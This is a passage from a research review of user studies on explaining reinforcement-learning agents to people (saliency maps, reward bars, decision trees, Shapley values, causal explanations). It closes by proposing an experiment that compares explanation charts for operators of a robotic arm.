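Studies of reinforcement-learning agents have mostly tested other kinds of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) divided 124 participants into four groups. One saw only a game-playing agent's actions and their results. The other three also saw maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, bars showing the rewards it expected, or both. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

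Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitated a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them to work out the agent's action in four situations. The study also calculated Shapley values for the agent, but the participants used only the tree. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the tree's branches, but it is little evidence of whether Shapley values would have helped.

Other studies come closer to the missing comparison. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared SHAP with an interactive causal graph among non-experts, but the two differ in presentation as well as causal content. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) asked participants to predict an agent's next action after seeing either a causal explanation, one that named only the relevant variables, or no explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 participants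 tried to identify what had caused an agent to make a mistake, 37 with explanations and 33 without.

A direct comparison for controllers could combine these tasks. Three groups of operators would see the same arm and bar charts in the same format. One group's charts would show marginal values, another's would show causal values, and the third's would show direct and full effects separately. The operators would then predict how the arm responds to a false reading and to a real push, and a simulator would supply the correct answers. A control group given no explanation would show whether the charts improve operators' predictions or only make operators more confident in their predictions.
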